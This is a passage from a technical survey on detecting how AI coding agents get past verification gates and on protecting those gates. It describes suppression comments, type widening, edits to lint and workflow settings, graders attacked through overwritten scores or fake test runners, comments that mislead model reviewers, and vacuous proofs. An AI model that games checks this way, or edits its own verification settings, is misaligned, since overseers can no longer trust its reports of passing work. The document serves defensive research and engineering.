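| Text search | The changed lines | Search for known spellings, such as `@ts-ignore` | Matching lines | Misses hatches that look like ordinary code |
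| Syntax-tree rule | The parsed file | Look for certain kinds of comment or expression | Matching places | Can't judge whether an exception is justified |
| Version comparison | The old and new versions | Match each suppression to one in the old version | Suppressions without a match | Moved code can look new |
| Unused-suppression report | The code and its checker | Record which suppressions hide a complaint | Suppressions that hide nothing | Never lists one that hides a real fault |
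| Second run | The code and its checker | Check again with suppressions switched off | The hidden complaints | Doesn't affect casts or `any` |
| Review | The change and the results above | A person or model judges each case | Acceptance or rejection | Slow, and comments can mislead the reviewer |

Precision is the share of reported cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that a method reports. Few published measurements of either exist for suppressions.

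### Searching text and syntax

Suppression comments are easy to search for because they have distinctive spellings. Type assertions are harder because TypeScript also uses `as` to rename imports and `!` to mean "not", so a search for either returns many harmless lines. The search also has to cover every tool the project uses. *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked at 3,094 projects that used at least one of five popular Python linters and found that over half used more than one. All five linters accept instructions written in the code.

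A syntax-tree rule runs on the parsed file, so it can distinguish a real suppression from a string that contains the same words. One example is typescript-eslint's *ban-ts-comment*, an ESLint rule that by default reports `@ts-ignore` and `@ts-nocheck`, which turns off type checking for a whole file. By default, it allows `@ts-expect-error` with a description of at least three characters, so "TODO" is enough. The strict configuration requires ten. A project can also require a format, such as an error number followed by "because" and a reason, but the rule can't check whether the reason is true.

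Mypy can require every ignore comment to name the kind of error it hides. In an example from mypy's *Error codes for optional checks*, a programmer deliberately puts a number into a text attribute called `name`, but misspells the attribute:

```python
f.nme = 42  # type: ignore
f.nme = 42  # type: ignore[assignment]
```

The first comment hides the misspelling as well. The second hides only the type mismatch, so mypy reports that `nme` doesn't exist.

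For projects that can't always follow `ban-ts-comment`, typescript-eslint suggests disabling it with ESLint comments, as bobbyhadz's tutorial does. So a gate that relies on the rule must also check for those comments.

### Comparing the old and new versions

Most established projects already contain suppressions, so a gate can't reject all code that has them. It could limit the total instead, but removing old suppressions would then make room for new ones. Suppose a project has 40 suppressions and the gate allows at most one more. If an agent removes three and adds four, the total rises to 41 and the change passes with four new suppressions that nobody has examined.

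The agent may have removed the three suppressions without fixing anything. In the projects that Hu and colleagues studied, about half of the suppressions hid no warnings. At that rate, an agent could delete 20 of the 40 without triggering any warnings, then add 21 that hide real faults.

ESLint's *Introducing bulk suppressions* (2025) describes a feature with a similar weakness. When a team silences its old violations in bulk, ESLint saves only the number of violations of each rule in each file. If an agent fixes one of two saved violations but adds another of the same rule, the number is still two and ESLint reports nothing. If the number rises to five, ESLint reports all five because the saved count doesn't show which are new. Rush Stack's patch for ESLint instead records the rule, the file and the enclosing class or method. It can catch a new violation in a different method, but not a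 second one of the same rule in the same method.

A better rule is to list every suppression in the new version that matches none in the old version. In the example, 37 suppressions match and the list contains the other four. A script can describe each suppression by its file, its rule and the code it covers, then subtract one collection from the other:

```python
from collections import Counter

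net_new = Counter(new_version) - Counter(old_version)
```

`Counter` counts duplicates, so if two identical suppressions become three, the result contains one. The old version has to be the one the agent started from. If the gate compares each commit only with the previous one, a suppression added in the agent's first commit counts as old by the second. The TLA-Verus check for net-new hatches applies the same rule to Verus's markers.

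Moved code causes many of the false alarms. If an agent splits a long file in two, the suppressions in the second half disappear from one file and appear in another, so a script that identifies them by file reports them all as new. Every way of identifying a suppression has some weakness of this kind:

| How the script identifies a suppression | Harmless edit that causes a false alarm | New suppression that it can miss |
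|---|---|---|
| File and line number | Adding a line above it | One on a line where an old one used to be |
| File, function and rule | Renaming the function | One that replaces an old one in the same function |
| Rule and text of the covered line | Renaming a variable on that line | The same line moved to a place where it is no longer safe |

A script can reduce false alarms by pairing a removed suppression with an added one that covers the same text. A reviewer should still look at each pair, since a cast may have been safe in the old function only because of a check just above it.

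The closest published measurements concern warnings, not suppressions. *Tracking the Evolution of Static Code Warnings* (2022) presents StaticTracker, which matches warnings from two Java analysers across versions of a program. On 3,451 warnings from four large projects, its precision was 90.3%, compared with 64.4% for the best earlier method. In a further test on 2,014 commits, it was right about 1,184 of the 1,312 changes it reported (90.2%).

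*Tracking the Evolution of Static Code Warnings* also breaks down 231 of the tool's errors. Refactoring caused 78, shifted code 32 and other drastic edits 68. In the remaining 53, the tool failed to distinguish warnings that someone had fixed from those that disappeared for another reason. Because these figures measure precision, they don't show how many new warnings the tool missed. Matching suppressions may be easier, since the comment usually moves with the code, but nobody seems to have measured this.

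### Suppressions that hide nothing

A checker can record which suppressions hide a problem and report those that hide nothing. ESLint does this by default, according to its *Command Line Interface Reference*, but only as a warning. The gate still passes unless the team makes the warning an error or sets the warning limit to zero.

If a project turns on `warn_unused_ignores`, mypy reports unused ignore comments as errors, except in code that can't run on the current platform or Python version. A comment can also prevent this error by listing `unused-ignore` among the errors it hides. Mypy provides this option for imports that fail only under some Python versions, but an agent could add it to any ignore comment.

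In Rust, the corresponding construct is the `expect` attribute, an instruction to the compiler attached to a piece of code:

```rust
#[expect(unused_variables, reason = "the next protocol version needs it")]
let checksum = read_checksum();
```

According to Rust's *Diagnostic attributes*, the `expect` attribute hides the named warning and makes the compiler issue another one if there was nothing to hide. The older `allow` attribute hides the warning but never reports that it has become unnecessary. Both attributes apply only to lints, so neither can hide a type error or a borrow checker error.

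The reason is optional by default. Clippy, Rust's official linter, has a rule that requires one for both `allow` and `expect`, and another that suggests replacing `allow` with `expect`. Projects have to turn on each rule individually. Ojeda (2024), who maintains the Rust code in the Linux kernel, wrote on a mailing list that the kernel might adopt the first rule eventually, but probably couldn't easily adopt the second. Kernel builds for different machines include different code, so a warning can appear in one build and not in another. An `expect` for that warning would cause a new warning in any build where the original doesn't appear.

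Java's compiler may gain a similar report. Bylokhov (2026) took part in the review of a proposed warning for `@SuppressWarnings` annotations that suppress nothing.

These reports don't list a suppression that an agent uses to hide a real error, because that suppression is in use. They mainly help with removing stale suppression comments, which could hide a later error, or which an agent could delete to make room for new ones under a limit on the total number of suppressions.

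### Checking again without the suppressions

With the `--no-inline-config` option, ESLint ignores every comment that changes its rules. A gate can run ESLint once normally and once with this option. Comments had hidden any problems that appear only in the second run. The gate can do this for both the old and new versions of the code to find which hidden problems are new.

Comparing suppression comments misses new warnings hidden by an old comment, but a second run catches them. Hu and colleagues found a test file in which one old comment hid 56 later warnings, all of which a second run would have listed.

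The option also cancels comments that declare global variables, so ESLint may report those variables as undefined. It doesn't affect rules that a settings file has turned off, or `@ts-ignore`, which is an instruction to TypeScript's compiler. For a checker without such an option, a script can delete the suppression comments from a temporary copy and check that copy. Casts are harder to remove this way because later code may depend on the types they assert. Lean proofs don't have this problem because Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on without changing the proof.

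A gate can also miss hidden findings if it runs another tool with its default settings. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, October 2026) examined the code of 12 open-source scanners that use language models to find security holes. Many of them also run a conventional analyser, such as Semgrep, which searches code for dangerous patterns. In two scanners, a suppression in the scanned code could hide a finding without leaving any sign in the report.

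| Scanner | Effect of a suppression in the code |
|---|---|
| Cisco's ai-deep-sast | `# nosemgrep` hides Semgrep's finding on that line |
| raptor, Semgrep scan | None, because raptor tells Semgrep to ignore such comments |
| raptor, optional compiler scan | Hides the compiler's warning, though another analyser may still find the fault |
| raptor, separate compiler check | raptor notices the marker and doesn't treat the lack of a warning as evidence of safety |

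For example, ai-deep-sast reported `return eval(data)`, which runs whatever code `data` contains, but didn't report the same line when it ended with `# nosemgrep`. Semgrep's `--disable-nosem` option would have kept the finding, but ai-deep-sast didn't use it.

Evron did not measure how often such comments hide real vulnerabilities. Evron looked most closely at raptor and OpenAnt, two scanners Evron helps maintain, so the study is weaker evidence about the other ten scanners. The maintainers fixed many of the problems before publication, including those in raptor and OpenAnt.

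The study's hypothetical attacker can write code and comments but can't change the scanner. A coding agent that has to clear a scanner's findings is in the same position. Evron recommends testing scanners with edits that don't change what the program does. A team could add a suppression comment to a line with a known fault and see whether its gate still reports the fault.

### Declaring every exception

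A tool called thai-lint has a check for what it calls "lazy ignores", meant for AI coding assistants that add suppressions without fixing the problem. It requires each file to declare its suppressions in a comment at the top:

```python
"""
Purpose: Send orders to the warehouse

Suppressions:
    - arg-type: the client library converts the order number
"""

send(order_number)  # type: ignore[arg-type]
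```

thai-lint's *Lazy Ignores Linter* describes how the check works. It finds the suppressions in the code, extracts the rule that each one names, and looks for that rule in the declaration. It reports any suppression without a declaration, and any declaration without a suppression. The check covers the common comments for Python and TypeScript checkers as well as skipped tests, but doesn't list casts or `any` among its patterns. By default, it ignores everything in the `tests` folder.

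According to the error message, a suppression requires human approval and the agent must not add one without permission. But thai-lint can't verify that anybody gave permission. It checks only that the declaration exists, and an agent that can edit the code can also write the declaration. An agent that keeps editing until the errors stop may write it, since the message shows the missing entry with a blank for the reason.

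The matching is also broad, so one declaration of `arg-type` covers every suppression of that rule in the file, including any that an agent adds later for a different reason. The check is still useful because it collects the exceptions and their stated reasons in one place for reviewers. Its documentation gives no measured precision or recall.

### Changes that leave no marker

An agent that can't use a suppression may clear the error another way. The simplest is to delete the code, as Wynter's agents sometimes did. A tool that checks only the files in the new version will miss the deletion. Evron found that deepsec, Vercel's scanner, skips deleted files when it scans a pull request, even if one of them contained a security check. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) suggests that reviewers look more closely at agents' pull requests that delete a lot of code, but says more work is needed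 to link such changes to later problems. Listing the functions and tests that are in the old version but missing from the new one would give reviewers a more specific warning.

An agent can also widen a type until the error disappears:

```ts
function setSize(size: "small" | "large") { /* ... */ }

setSize("lrage");
```

TypeScript rejects the misspelled call. If the agent changes the parameter's type to `string`, the compiler accepts this call and every future misspelling. The change contains no comment, cast or `any`, and programmers often have good reasons to widen a type. A gate can find such edits by comparing the functions' declared types in both versions, but a person still has to decide whether the function should accept the wider type.

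Some wide types are less obvious. In Python, `list` without an element type means a list of `Any`, which mypy treats much as TypeScript treats `any`. If mypy can't find an imported module and an ignore comment hides the error, every type from that module becomes `Any`. One comment on an import line can therefore weaken checks throughout the file. Mypy has options that report both cases, and another that reports every explicit `Any`.

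Run-time checks are the hardest substitutes to judge:

```python
def send_receipt(order: Order) -> None:
    if order.email is None:
        return
    deliver(order.email)
```

If an order's email address can be missing, mypy rejects the call to `deliver` unless the code first checks that there is an address. With that check, the code is correctly typed, but a customer without an address gets no receipt and nobody finds out. Skipping the receipt may be the right behaviour, or it may hide a fault in the code that created the order.

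Mypy can help find checks that the types make unnecessary, by reporting conditions that are always true and code that can never run. These reports won't include a check that clears a type error, because the types make that check necessary. To tell whether it is really needed, someone has to know whether an order can lack an address.

### Reviewing what the tools find

Reviewers can't rely on an agent's description of its change to mention a suppression. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* found that agents' descriptions generally match their edits in meaning, but a description can match overall and still omit a one-line suppression. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found serious mismatches in 1.7% of agents' pull requests, including some descriptions that claimed changes the agent never made and others that understated how much it had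 changed.

A model can do the first reading, but the code's author can influence the model through comments. Evron planted a comment claiming that the code was safe, and in one of three runs the scanner RepoAudit dropped a real finding. In one of two larger studies Evron cites, comments arguing that code was safe had no significant overall effect on eight models. In the other, a comment containing a fake verdict, in the format the detector expected from its own model, changed 55% to 99% of correct detections to "benign".

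Safety comments on unsafe Rust code pose a similar problem. A review tool from Trail of Bits lowers a finding's severity if its model judges that the comment's argument holds, and leaves the severity unchanged if the comment is wrong or a mere formality. The rule is sensible, but the result depends on how well the model can check an argument that the code's author wrote. OpenAI's Codex Security dismisses a finding only on evidence from the source code, so a comment that merely calls the code safe isn't enough. BenchShield's detector uses records from outside the agent's control for a similar reason.

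False alarms take up reviewers' time. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) studied how developers responded to review comments from coding agents. Developers accepted the feedback in 114 discussions and said the code was an intentional design decision in 112 others. These comments covered all kinds of problems, but suppressions are especially likely to be deliberate.

About one in five of CodeCureAgent's suppressions hid a real problem, which is the best available estimate of how often an agent's suppression is wrong. At that rate, a reviewer would have to read about five new suppressions to find one that does. The share is probably higher for ordinary coding agents, but there is no comparable figure.

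Teams can save time by reviewing the riskier suppressions first. In the study of Python linters, Yang and colleagues found that projects mostly switch off style rules. An exception to a rule about blank lines needs less attention than one that hides a type error or a security warning. Hu and colleagues recommend that checkers put warnings about third-party code in a separate category.

Banning suppressions would save reviewers from checking them, but it could push agents to delete code or widen types instead, and those changes are harder to find. A project may be safer if it lets an agent write `@ts-expect-error` with a reason and sends each new one to a reviewer. No published experiment seems to have compared the two policies.

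## Keeping verification settings out of the agent's control

A gate that searches for new suppressions still depends on the project's settings. If an agent can edit those settings, it can switch off a check for the whole project without adding anything to the source code. In the shop example, changing `"strict": true` to `false` in TypeScript's settings file clears the error about the missing email address and every similar error in the project. A search for new casts, `any` types or suppression comments finds nothing.

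### What needs protecting

| What the agent edits | Example of one edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler strictness flags | Turn off strict null checking | The compiler stops reporting missing values anywhere in the project |
| Lint rules | Lower a rule from error to warning | The linter still prints the complaint, but the gate passes |
| Excluded paths | Add a billing folder to the linter's ignore list | No rule applies in that folder, even to files that arrive later |
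| Pre-commit hooks | Delete one command | The check no longer runs before each commit |
| Workflow files | Let the job continue when the lint step fails | The gate passes whatever the linter finds |
| Package scripts | Replace the type-check command with one that prints "ok" | The workflow runs as before but checks nothing |
| Dependency versions | Go back to an older checker | Bugs that newer versions fixed return |
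| The agent's instruction file | Add a line that permits suppressions | Every later session starts with that permission |

Package scripts are easy to overlook because a workflow often runs a command such as `npm run typecheck` that is defined in a different file, `package.json`. An old checker version can matter just as much, since DeepSeek's small prover exploited a Lean bug specific to the version its grader used.

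Settings files can also load other files. A TypeScript project may take most of its flags from a shared file that `tsconfig.json` extends, so the team has to protect both.

The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, recommends extra scrutiny for any file that runs automatically during a build, test or deployment. It states, without giving figures, that the most common failure in reviewing agents' work is overlooking unrequested edits, because reviewers concentrate on the change they asked for.

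Teams can protect these files in four main ways:

| Protection | What enforces it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Nothing except the agent's compliance | The agent can ignore or misread them |
| Local hooks and permission rules | Software on the machine where the agent works | The agent may be able to skip or change them |
| Owner approval with branch rules | The service that hosts the code | An owner can approve without looking closely |
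| Separate grading with trusted settings | A machine or account the agent doesn't control | The grader may have weak criteria or count an error as a pass |

### Written instructions

Most coding agents read a file called `AGENTS.md` in the project's top folder, while Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`. The tool adds the file to the model's prompt when a session starts and keeps it there (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026, *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*). A team could write: "Do not edit compiler or lint settings. If a check seems wrong, stop and explain why." This instruction takes a minute to write and makes clear that "make the type check pass" doesn't include changing the check.

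That line may be one of many instructions in the file. Of the 100 popular projects that dos Santos and colleagues examined, 62% had an instruction file that repeated rules a linter or formatter already enforces, and 42% had one that was too long. They quote Anthropic's advice that Claude follows instructions less closely when a file exceeds 200 lines and may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules.

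Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared a 278-word rules file with an enforced gate. Four agents worked on small web projects: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. All except Gemini CLI also faced four boundaries:

- The approved web address refused a request, but a forbidden one would have accepted it.
- A destructive administrator command offered a shortcut.
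- A planted instruction asked the agent to send its access token to another address.
- A project file recommended an invented software package.

Dhuri turned off the tools' permission prompts and gave each agent the rules file, no file, or a neutral file with no checkable rules. In the boundary tests, the rules file also included one rule about the boundary being tested. With the neutral file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs, two with Codex CLI and two with OpenCode. In the package test, which never had a gate, no agent added the invented package in the 30 runs with the rules file or with no file.

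At the other three boundaries, an error in Dhuri's script ruined the main comparison. The script should have done the runs with and without the rules file both with the gate and without it. It did them only with the gate, so the study can't show whether the rules file would have prevented crossings there. In these runs, OpenCode tried to cross in 3 of 45 without the file and 2 of 45 with it, and the gate blocked every attempt.

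The samples are also small, with 15 runs for each combination of boundary and file. Zero crossings in 15 runs is compatible with a true crossing rate of up to about 20%. None of the boundaries was a checker setting, so the results apply to checker settings only by analogy.

The rules file seemed to influence OpenCode. In all five runs of one test without the file, the agent used an access token it had found in the project. With the file, the gate blocked one attempt to use such a token, and none reached the service.

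But the file also lowered Codex CLI's score on Dhuri's hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. One of the file's rules required requests that can be repeated, such as payments, to carry a key so that the server recognises duplicates. Codex CLI demanded this key in places where the task didn't require it, although another rule required agents to do exactly what the task specified.

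### Local hooks and permission rules

Git can run a script called a pre-commit hook before each commit and cancel the commit if the script fails. A project could use one to reject any commit that changes `tsconfig.json`. But `git commit --no-verify` skips the hook, and an agent with the developer's permissions can also edit or delete it. Hooks help prevent accidental changes, but they can't stop an agent that is looking for a way past them.

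Coding agents can ask the developer before they edit a file or run a command, and a team can forbid particular actions. But a rule that only blocks the agent's editing tool from changing a file may not stop the agent from writing and running a script that changes it.

Developers can also turn the prompts off. Dhuri did this with options including `--dangerously-skip-permissions` for Claude Code and `--yolo` for Gemini CLI. The equivalent for Codex CLI, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, also removes the tool's own sandbox. According to OWASP, many developers let agents act without asking, which gives the agents all the developer's permissions.

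The operating system can enforce a stricter limit. If the agent runs in a container under its own account and the settings files are read-only, its scripts can't change them either. Wynter protected the rule files in her experiment by making them read-only.

Even if the official settings are intact, the agent could write a second settings file and run the checker with that one. TypeScript's compiler and ESLint both let the user choose a settings file with a command-line option. An agent's report that the lint check passed is therefore weak evidence, and the run that decides whether to accept the work has to happen outside the agent's control.

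### Owner approval and branch rules

On GitHub, a file called `CODEOWNERS` assigns people or teams to parts of a project:

```
tsconfig*.json     @shop/build-team
eslint.config.*    @shop/build-team
package.json       @shop/build-team
AGENTS.md          @shop/build-team
/.github/          @shop/build-team
```

A branch rule can then block a merge until an owner of each changed file approves. The first four patterns match files in any folder because some tools let a settings file in a subfolder override the main one. The last line covers the workflow files, and also `CODEOWNERS` if the team keeps it in that folder. GitHub reads the ownership list from the branch that will receive the change, so an agent can't avoid an owner's review by removing that owner in the same pull request.

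Workflow files need this protection most. When a pull request changes a workflow, GitHub normally tests the pull request with the changed version. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) call this circular verification, because a pass from a workflow that the agent has just edited is not independent evidence. They recommend ownership rules for workflow folders, at least one approval from someone other than the author, and no automatic merging. A team can also keep the workflow that decides whether a pull request passes in another repository, where the agent can't edit it.

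Without such rules, many of these changes get no outside review. Soualhi and Suleiman studied 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025 in two datasets. They matched agents' pull requests that changed both application code and deployment files, such as workflows and container settings, with similar ones that changed only application code. In the matched samples, 43.1% of the mixed pull requests in one dataset and 56.2% in the other merged without a comment or review from another person. Half of these merges took 31 minutes or less.

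Deployment files had no consistent effect on review. In the larger dataset, 47.5% of agents' pull requests without these files received a formal review, compared with 53.1% of those with them. In the smaller dataset, the shares were 52.5% without and 36.2% with, though that comparison has only 80 matched pairs. For human authors, the share stayed at 72% to 73%.

The gap in review rates between agents and humans remained among outside contributors, who can't merge their own work. Reviewers looked at 82.7% of the humans' pull requests and 63.6% of the agents'. Soualhi and Suleiman describe this as a 63.7% reduction in the odds of review, which sounds larger than a difference of 19 percentage points.

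A merge without comments doesn't prove that nobody read the change, because the developer who ran the agent may have checked it without leaving one. The data are also more than a year old, and habits may have changed. But a team that wants a second person to look at its workflow files shouldn't rely on habit.

### Grading with trusted settings

The strongest protection is to ignore the agent's settings altogether. The gate takes the agent's source code, replaces the settings with a trusted copy and runs the checks in an environment the agent can't reach. In a TypeScript project, the core of this could be:

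```bash
git worktree add ../gate "$AGENT_COMMIT"
cd ../gate
git checkout "$BASE_COMMIT" -- tsconfig.json eslint.config.js \
  package.json package-lock.json
npm ci --ignore-scripts
npx tsc --noEmit && npx eslint .
```

The third command restores four files from the commit the agent started with, so if the agent turned off strict null checking, that edit has no effect. The fourth installs the checker versions listed in those files. The script still needs to remove any new settings files in subfolders, and it should run in a sandbox with no access to passwords or keys. Comparator does the same job for Lean with its challenge file and sandbox.

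To estimate how much isolation helps, Zheng and colleagues took 178 benchmark task packages with known exploits and asked which exploits each of six protections would have made impossible on its own.

| Protection, used alone | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Grader in a separate environment | Removes 82% to 95% of exposed tasks for each of four kinds of exposure |
| Grader files hidden until grading | Achieves most of the separate grader's effect on leaked answers |
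| Agent runs under a limited account | Removes about half the tasks with leaked answers, and about half of those where the agent can change the grader's files or programs |
| Task files read-only | Removes a third of the tasks where the agent can change the grader's files or programs |
| Restricted system calls and privileges | Removes 2% |
| No network access | Removes 2% |

The four kinds of exposure in the first row are leaked answers, agent control over the grader's files or programs, unauthorised files in the submission, and a score taken from a location the agent can write to. The estimates are for exploits that agents had already used or tried. Agents might have looked for another exploit if one had been blocked, so the real benefit could be smaller than estimated.

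None of the six protections helped with two other faults. One is a grader that counts an error, such as a test crash or timeout, as a pass. The other is a success criterion so weak that a worthless submission can meet it. Both faults are in how the grader scores a result, so moving the grader to another machine doesn't fix them.

Separation also fails if the settings travel with the submission, as they did when the Terminal-Bench 3 agent switched off Lean's kernel check.

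### Hardening a grader by attacking it

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested graders against real attacks. They first moved each grader into a separate sandbox that received only a specified list of the agent's files. Then, for up to 15 rounds, one instance of a model looked for a way to cheat, and another repaired the grader or shortened the list. On Terminal-Bench, both instances were GPT-5.6 Luna, which is weaker than the models that later attacked the resulting graders.

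The table shows the percentage of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| Type of attempt | Original grader | Separate grader | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with published exploits as hints | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with access to the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

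The researchers told the model to cheat, so the first three rows measure how easy the graders were to fool, not how often an agent would cheat unprompted.

The third row is the most relevant to ordinary software projects, where an agent can usually read the lint rules and workflow files. For an attacker with that knowledge, a separate grader made almost no difference. The repairs helped, but nearly two thirds of the attacks still worked.

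A separate grader wasn't enough to secure one task, repairing a function in the astronomy library Astropy, because the grader still received the whole project folder, including tests that the agent could replace. The repairing model limited the transfer to the one file that needed fixing and added its own tests. The attacking model then used that file to replace a comparison function from NumPy, a numerical library, with one that did nothing. After several more repairs, all three of Opus 5's attacks on the task failed.

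### Two working designs

For the proofs in TLA-Verus, Strelbytska and colleagues gave separate Linux accounts to the agent that writes proofs, the agent that reviews them and the gatekeeper, which is a set of ordinary programs. The gatekeeper owns the official repository, and the proving agent can't open its files.

1. The proving agent works on its own copy and sends commits to a development branch through the gatekeeper.
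2. It asks the gatekeeper to run the mechanical checks and to request a review.
3. The gatekeeper records each verdict in a ledger.
4. The agent asks for a merge into the main branch.
5. The gatekeeper merges only if the latest commit has passed the checks and the review, has never had a rejection, and the ledger is intact.

The rule about past rejections stops the agent from resubmitting the same commit over and over until a reviewer happens to accept it. But a trivial edit would create a new commit, so the agent could still make repeated attempts.

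The gatekeeper signs every ledger entry with a key that the proving agent can't read. Each entry also contains a hash of the previous one, so deleting an entry breaks the chain. The agent can read the ledger but can't write to it. It can run only eight commands as the gatekeeper: five to request checks, reviews, merges and status reports, two to fetch and send commits, and one to log refusals.

The reviewer in this design is a language model, and OWASP advises against treating AI approval as a substitute for human review. The same account setup would work equally well with a human reviewer.

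*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a benchmark whose graders have to run the agent's program, which is riskier than checking a proof. Each grader works on a copy of the agent's files in a separate container and rebuilds the program from source, because a prebuilt program in the agent's folder might not match the code beside it. The build and the program run under an account that can't read the expected answers or write the score.

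The researchers attacked early versions of their own graders and fixed what they found. In one attack, a background process overwrote the score. In another, a planted copy of a Java test runner reported that every test had passed.

A third attack changed only settings. The task was to update a Rails web application and remove its outdated code, but turning off the warnings about outdated code was enough to pass the check. The grader now captures those warnings inside the running program, where the settings can't silence them. For similar reasons, it reads the Rails version from the running application instead of the project's dependency file.

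These graders also give a score of zero if the build fails, a group of tests runs fewer cases than it should, or grading takes too long. This keeps an incomplete check from counting as a pass, a fault that isolation can't fix. A workflow can likewise fail whenever a check doesn't finish or examines fewer files than expected.

### When a setting has to change

Agents sometimes need to edit protected files. A new feature may require another package, generated code may belong on the linter's ignore list, and a compiler upgrade has to change the compiler's version number. The script above would undo these edits, so honest work would fail.

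Zeng, Zhong and colleagues show that an overly strict gate can make honest attempts fail. When they accepted repairs without checking them against honest solutions, Opus 5's success rate on honest attempts fell from 93.1% to 71.2%. In one case, a repair accepted all 11 known solutions, but a fresh attempt at the task revealed that it excluded a file needed by a new, equally valid solution.

Agents need a way to ask for an exception. The request could name the setting, the proposed value and the reason, and go to the owner as a separate pull request. The gate can check the agent's code with both the old and the new settings and list the errors that appear only with the old ones. The owner can then see, for example, that a new setting hides 40 type errors in the billing code, instead of relying on the agent's explanation alone.

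There is some evidence that agents will report an obstacle when they can't get past it. In all 30 of Dhuri's gated runs where the approved address refused a request, the agent stopped and reported the refusal, although in one run it had tried the forbidden address first.

The main drawback is the demand on the owners' time. In Soualhi and Suleiman's data, about one in ten of the agents' merged pull requests changed deployment files, whether or not they also changed application code. That share is manageable for most teams, but it leaves out most compiler and lint settings, which the study counted as application configuration or maintenance.

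Approval can also be slow. In the larger dataset, pull requests that changed only application code took a median of 3.5 hours to merge, while those that also changed deployment files took 16.6 hours. The smaller dataset showed no clear difference, probably in part because so many of its pull requests skipped review. When another person reviewed a pull request that changed both kinds of file, the median was 49.8 hours in the larger dataset and 15.6 hours in the smaller. Review may not have caused all of that delay, since people are more likely to review difficult changes.

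Teams can reduce the review load by having a script approve changes that only turn a rule on and send any change that makes errors disappear to an owner. Putting settings changes in their own pull requests also helps, because the agent's other work can continue under the old settings while the owner decides.

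## Weakened statements that pass without any escape hatch

Even if a team protects every setting and rejects every new escape hatch, an agent's proof can pass legitimately and still be worthless. A checker tests a proof only against its formal statement, which may not express what people wanted. In the obligation model, E is empty and every obligation in O holds, but O omits the obligation people cared about.

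### Weak, contradictory and trivial statements

This Dafny method should sort a list:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

The sorting method's postcondition requires only that the output be in ascending order. An empty list is in order, so Dafny verifies a method that ignores its input and returns an empty list. The specification also needs `multiset(r) == multiset(a)`, which requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times.

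A theorem with contradictory hypotheses is true whatever its conclusion, because it never applies to anything. This Lean theorem claims that the smallest positive period of a repeating sequence is always 1,000:

```lean
def Periodic (w : Nat → Nat) (p : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ i, w (i + p) = w i

theorem smallest_period (w : Nat → Nat) (n : Nat) (hn : 0 < n)
    (hp : Periodic w n) (hmin : ∀ m, m < n → ¬ Periodic w m) :
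    n = 1000 :=
  (hmin 0 hn (fun _ => rfl)).elim
```

The hypothesis `hmin` should rule out only smaller positive periods, but it rules out every period `m` below `n`, including 0. Every sequence has period 0, since shifting it by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so no sequence meets all the hypotheses. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes this mistake in an early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems. Adding the condition `0 < m` fixes it.

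A definition can also make a statement trivial:

```lean
def IsPrime (_ : Nat) : Prop := True

theorem prime_91 : IsPrime 91 := trivial
```

Under this definition every number is prime, even 91, which is 7 × 13. The proof that 91 is prime uses no axioms, so its axiom list shows no sign of a problem.

A trivial definition does this damage only if the final statement depends on it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 175,187 source files. A critic objected that the proof defines one of its geometric conditions as `True`. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, rebuilt the project, which took 52 hours, and confirmed that the proof uses that definition. But the theorem's statement is Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, which doesn't involve the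 geometric condition. The proof also depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the trivial definition doesn't weaken the result.

### Given statements and the agent's own

An agent can weaken a statement it was given. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) gives an example based on a 2025 Putnam competition problem about sets of positive integers. The altered file keeps the theorem's name but replaces the claim with "True if and only if True", which takes one word to prove. Comparing the file with a trusted copy, whether Comparator's challenge file or the original Verus program, catches this.

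If the agent writes the statement itself, there is no trusted copy to compare it with. This happens when somebody asks for verified code from an English description, or for a formal version of a textbook. The checker can then confirm only that the agent's work satisfies the statement the agent wrote.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun a published method in which a model writes Dafny programs that a compiler then translates into Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked, for example, that they would finish, but not that they would compute the right answer. The model may have been following the example in its prompt, which had no postcondition either, rather than avoiding the hard part.

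The researchers' own system requires a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% failed on another. These failures could come from specifications that missed part of the task, faulty tests, or mistakes in the translation from Dafny to Rust. An agent can also meet the requirement with a named condition that is always true and therefore specifies nothing.

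### Faults in benchmark statements

A trusted copy helps only if it is correct. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five Lean benchmarks with programs that search for common mistakes and found 4,833 possible faults in about 10,000 problems. For 398 of them, the programs produced evidence that Lean can check, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a proof that its hypotheses contradict each other.

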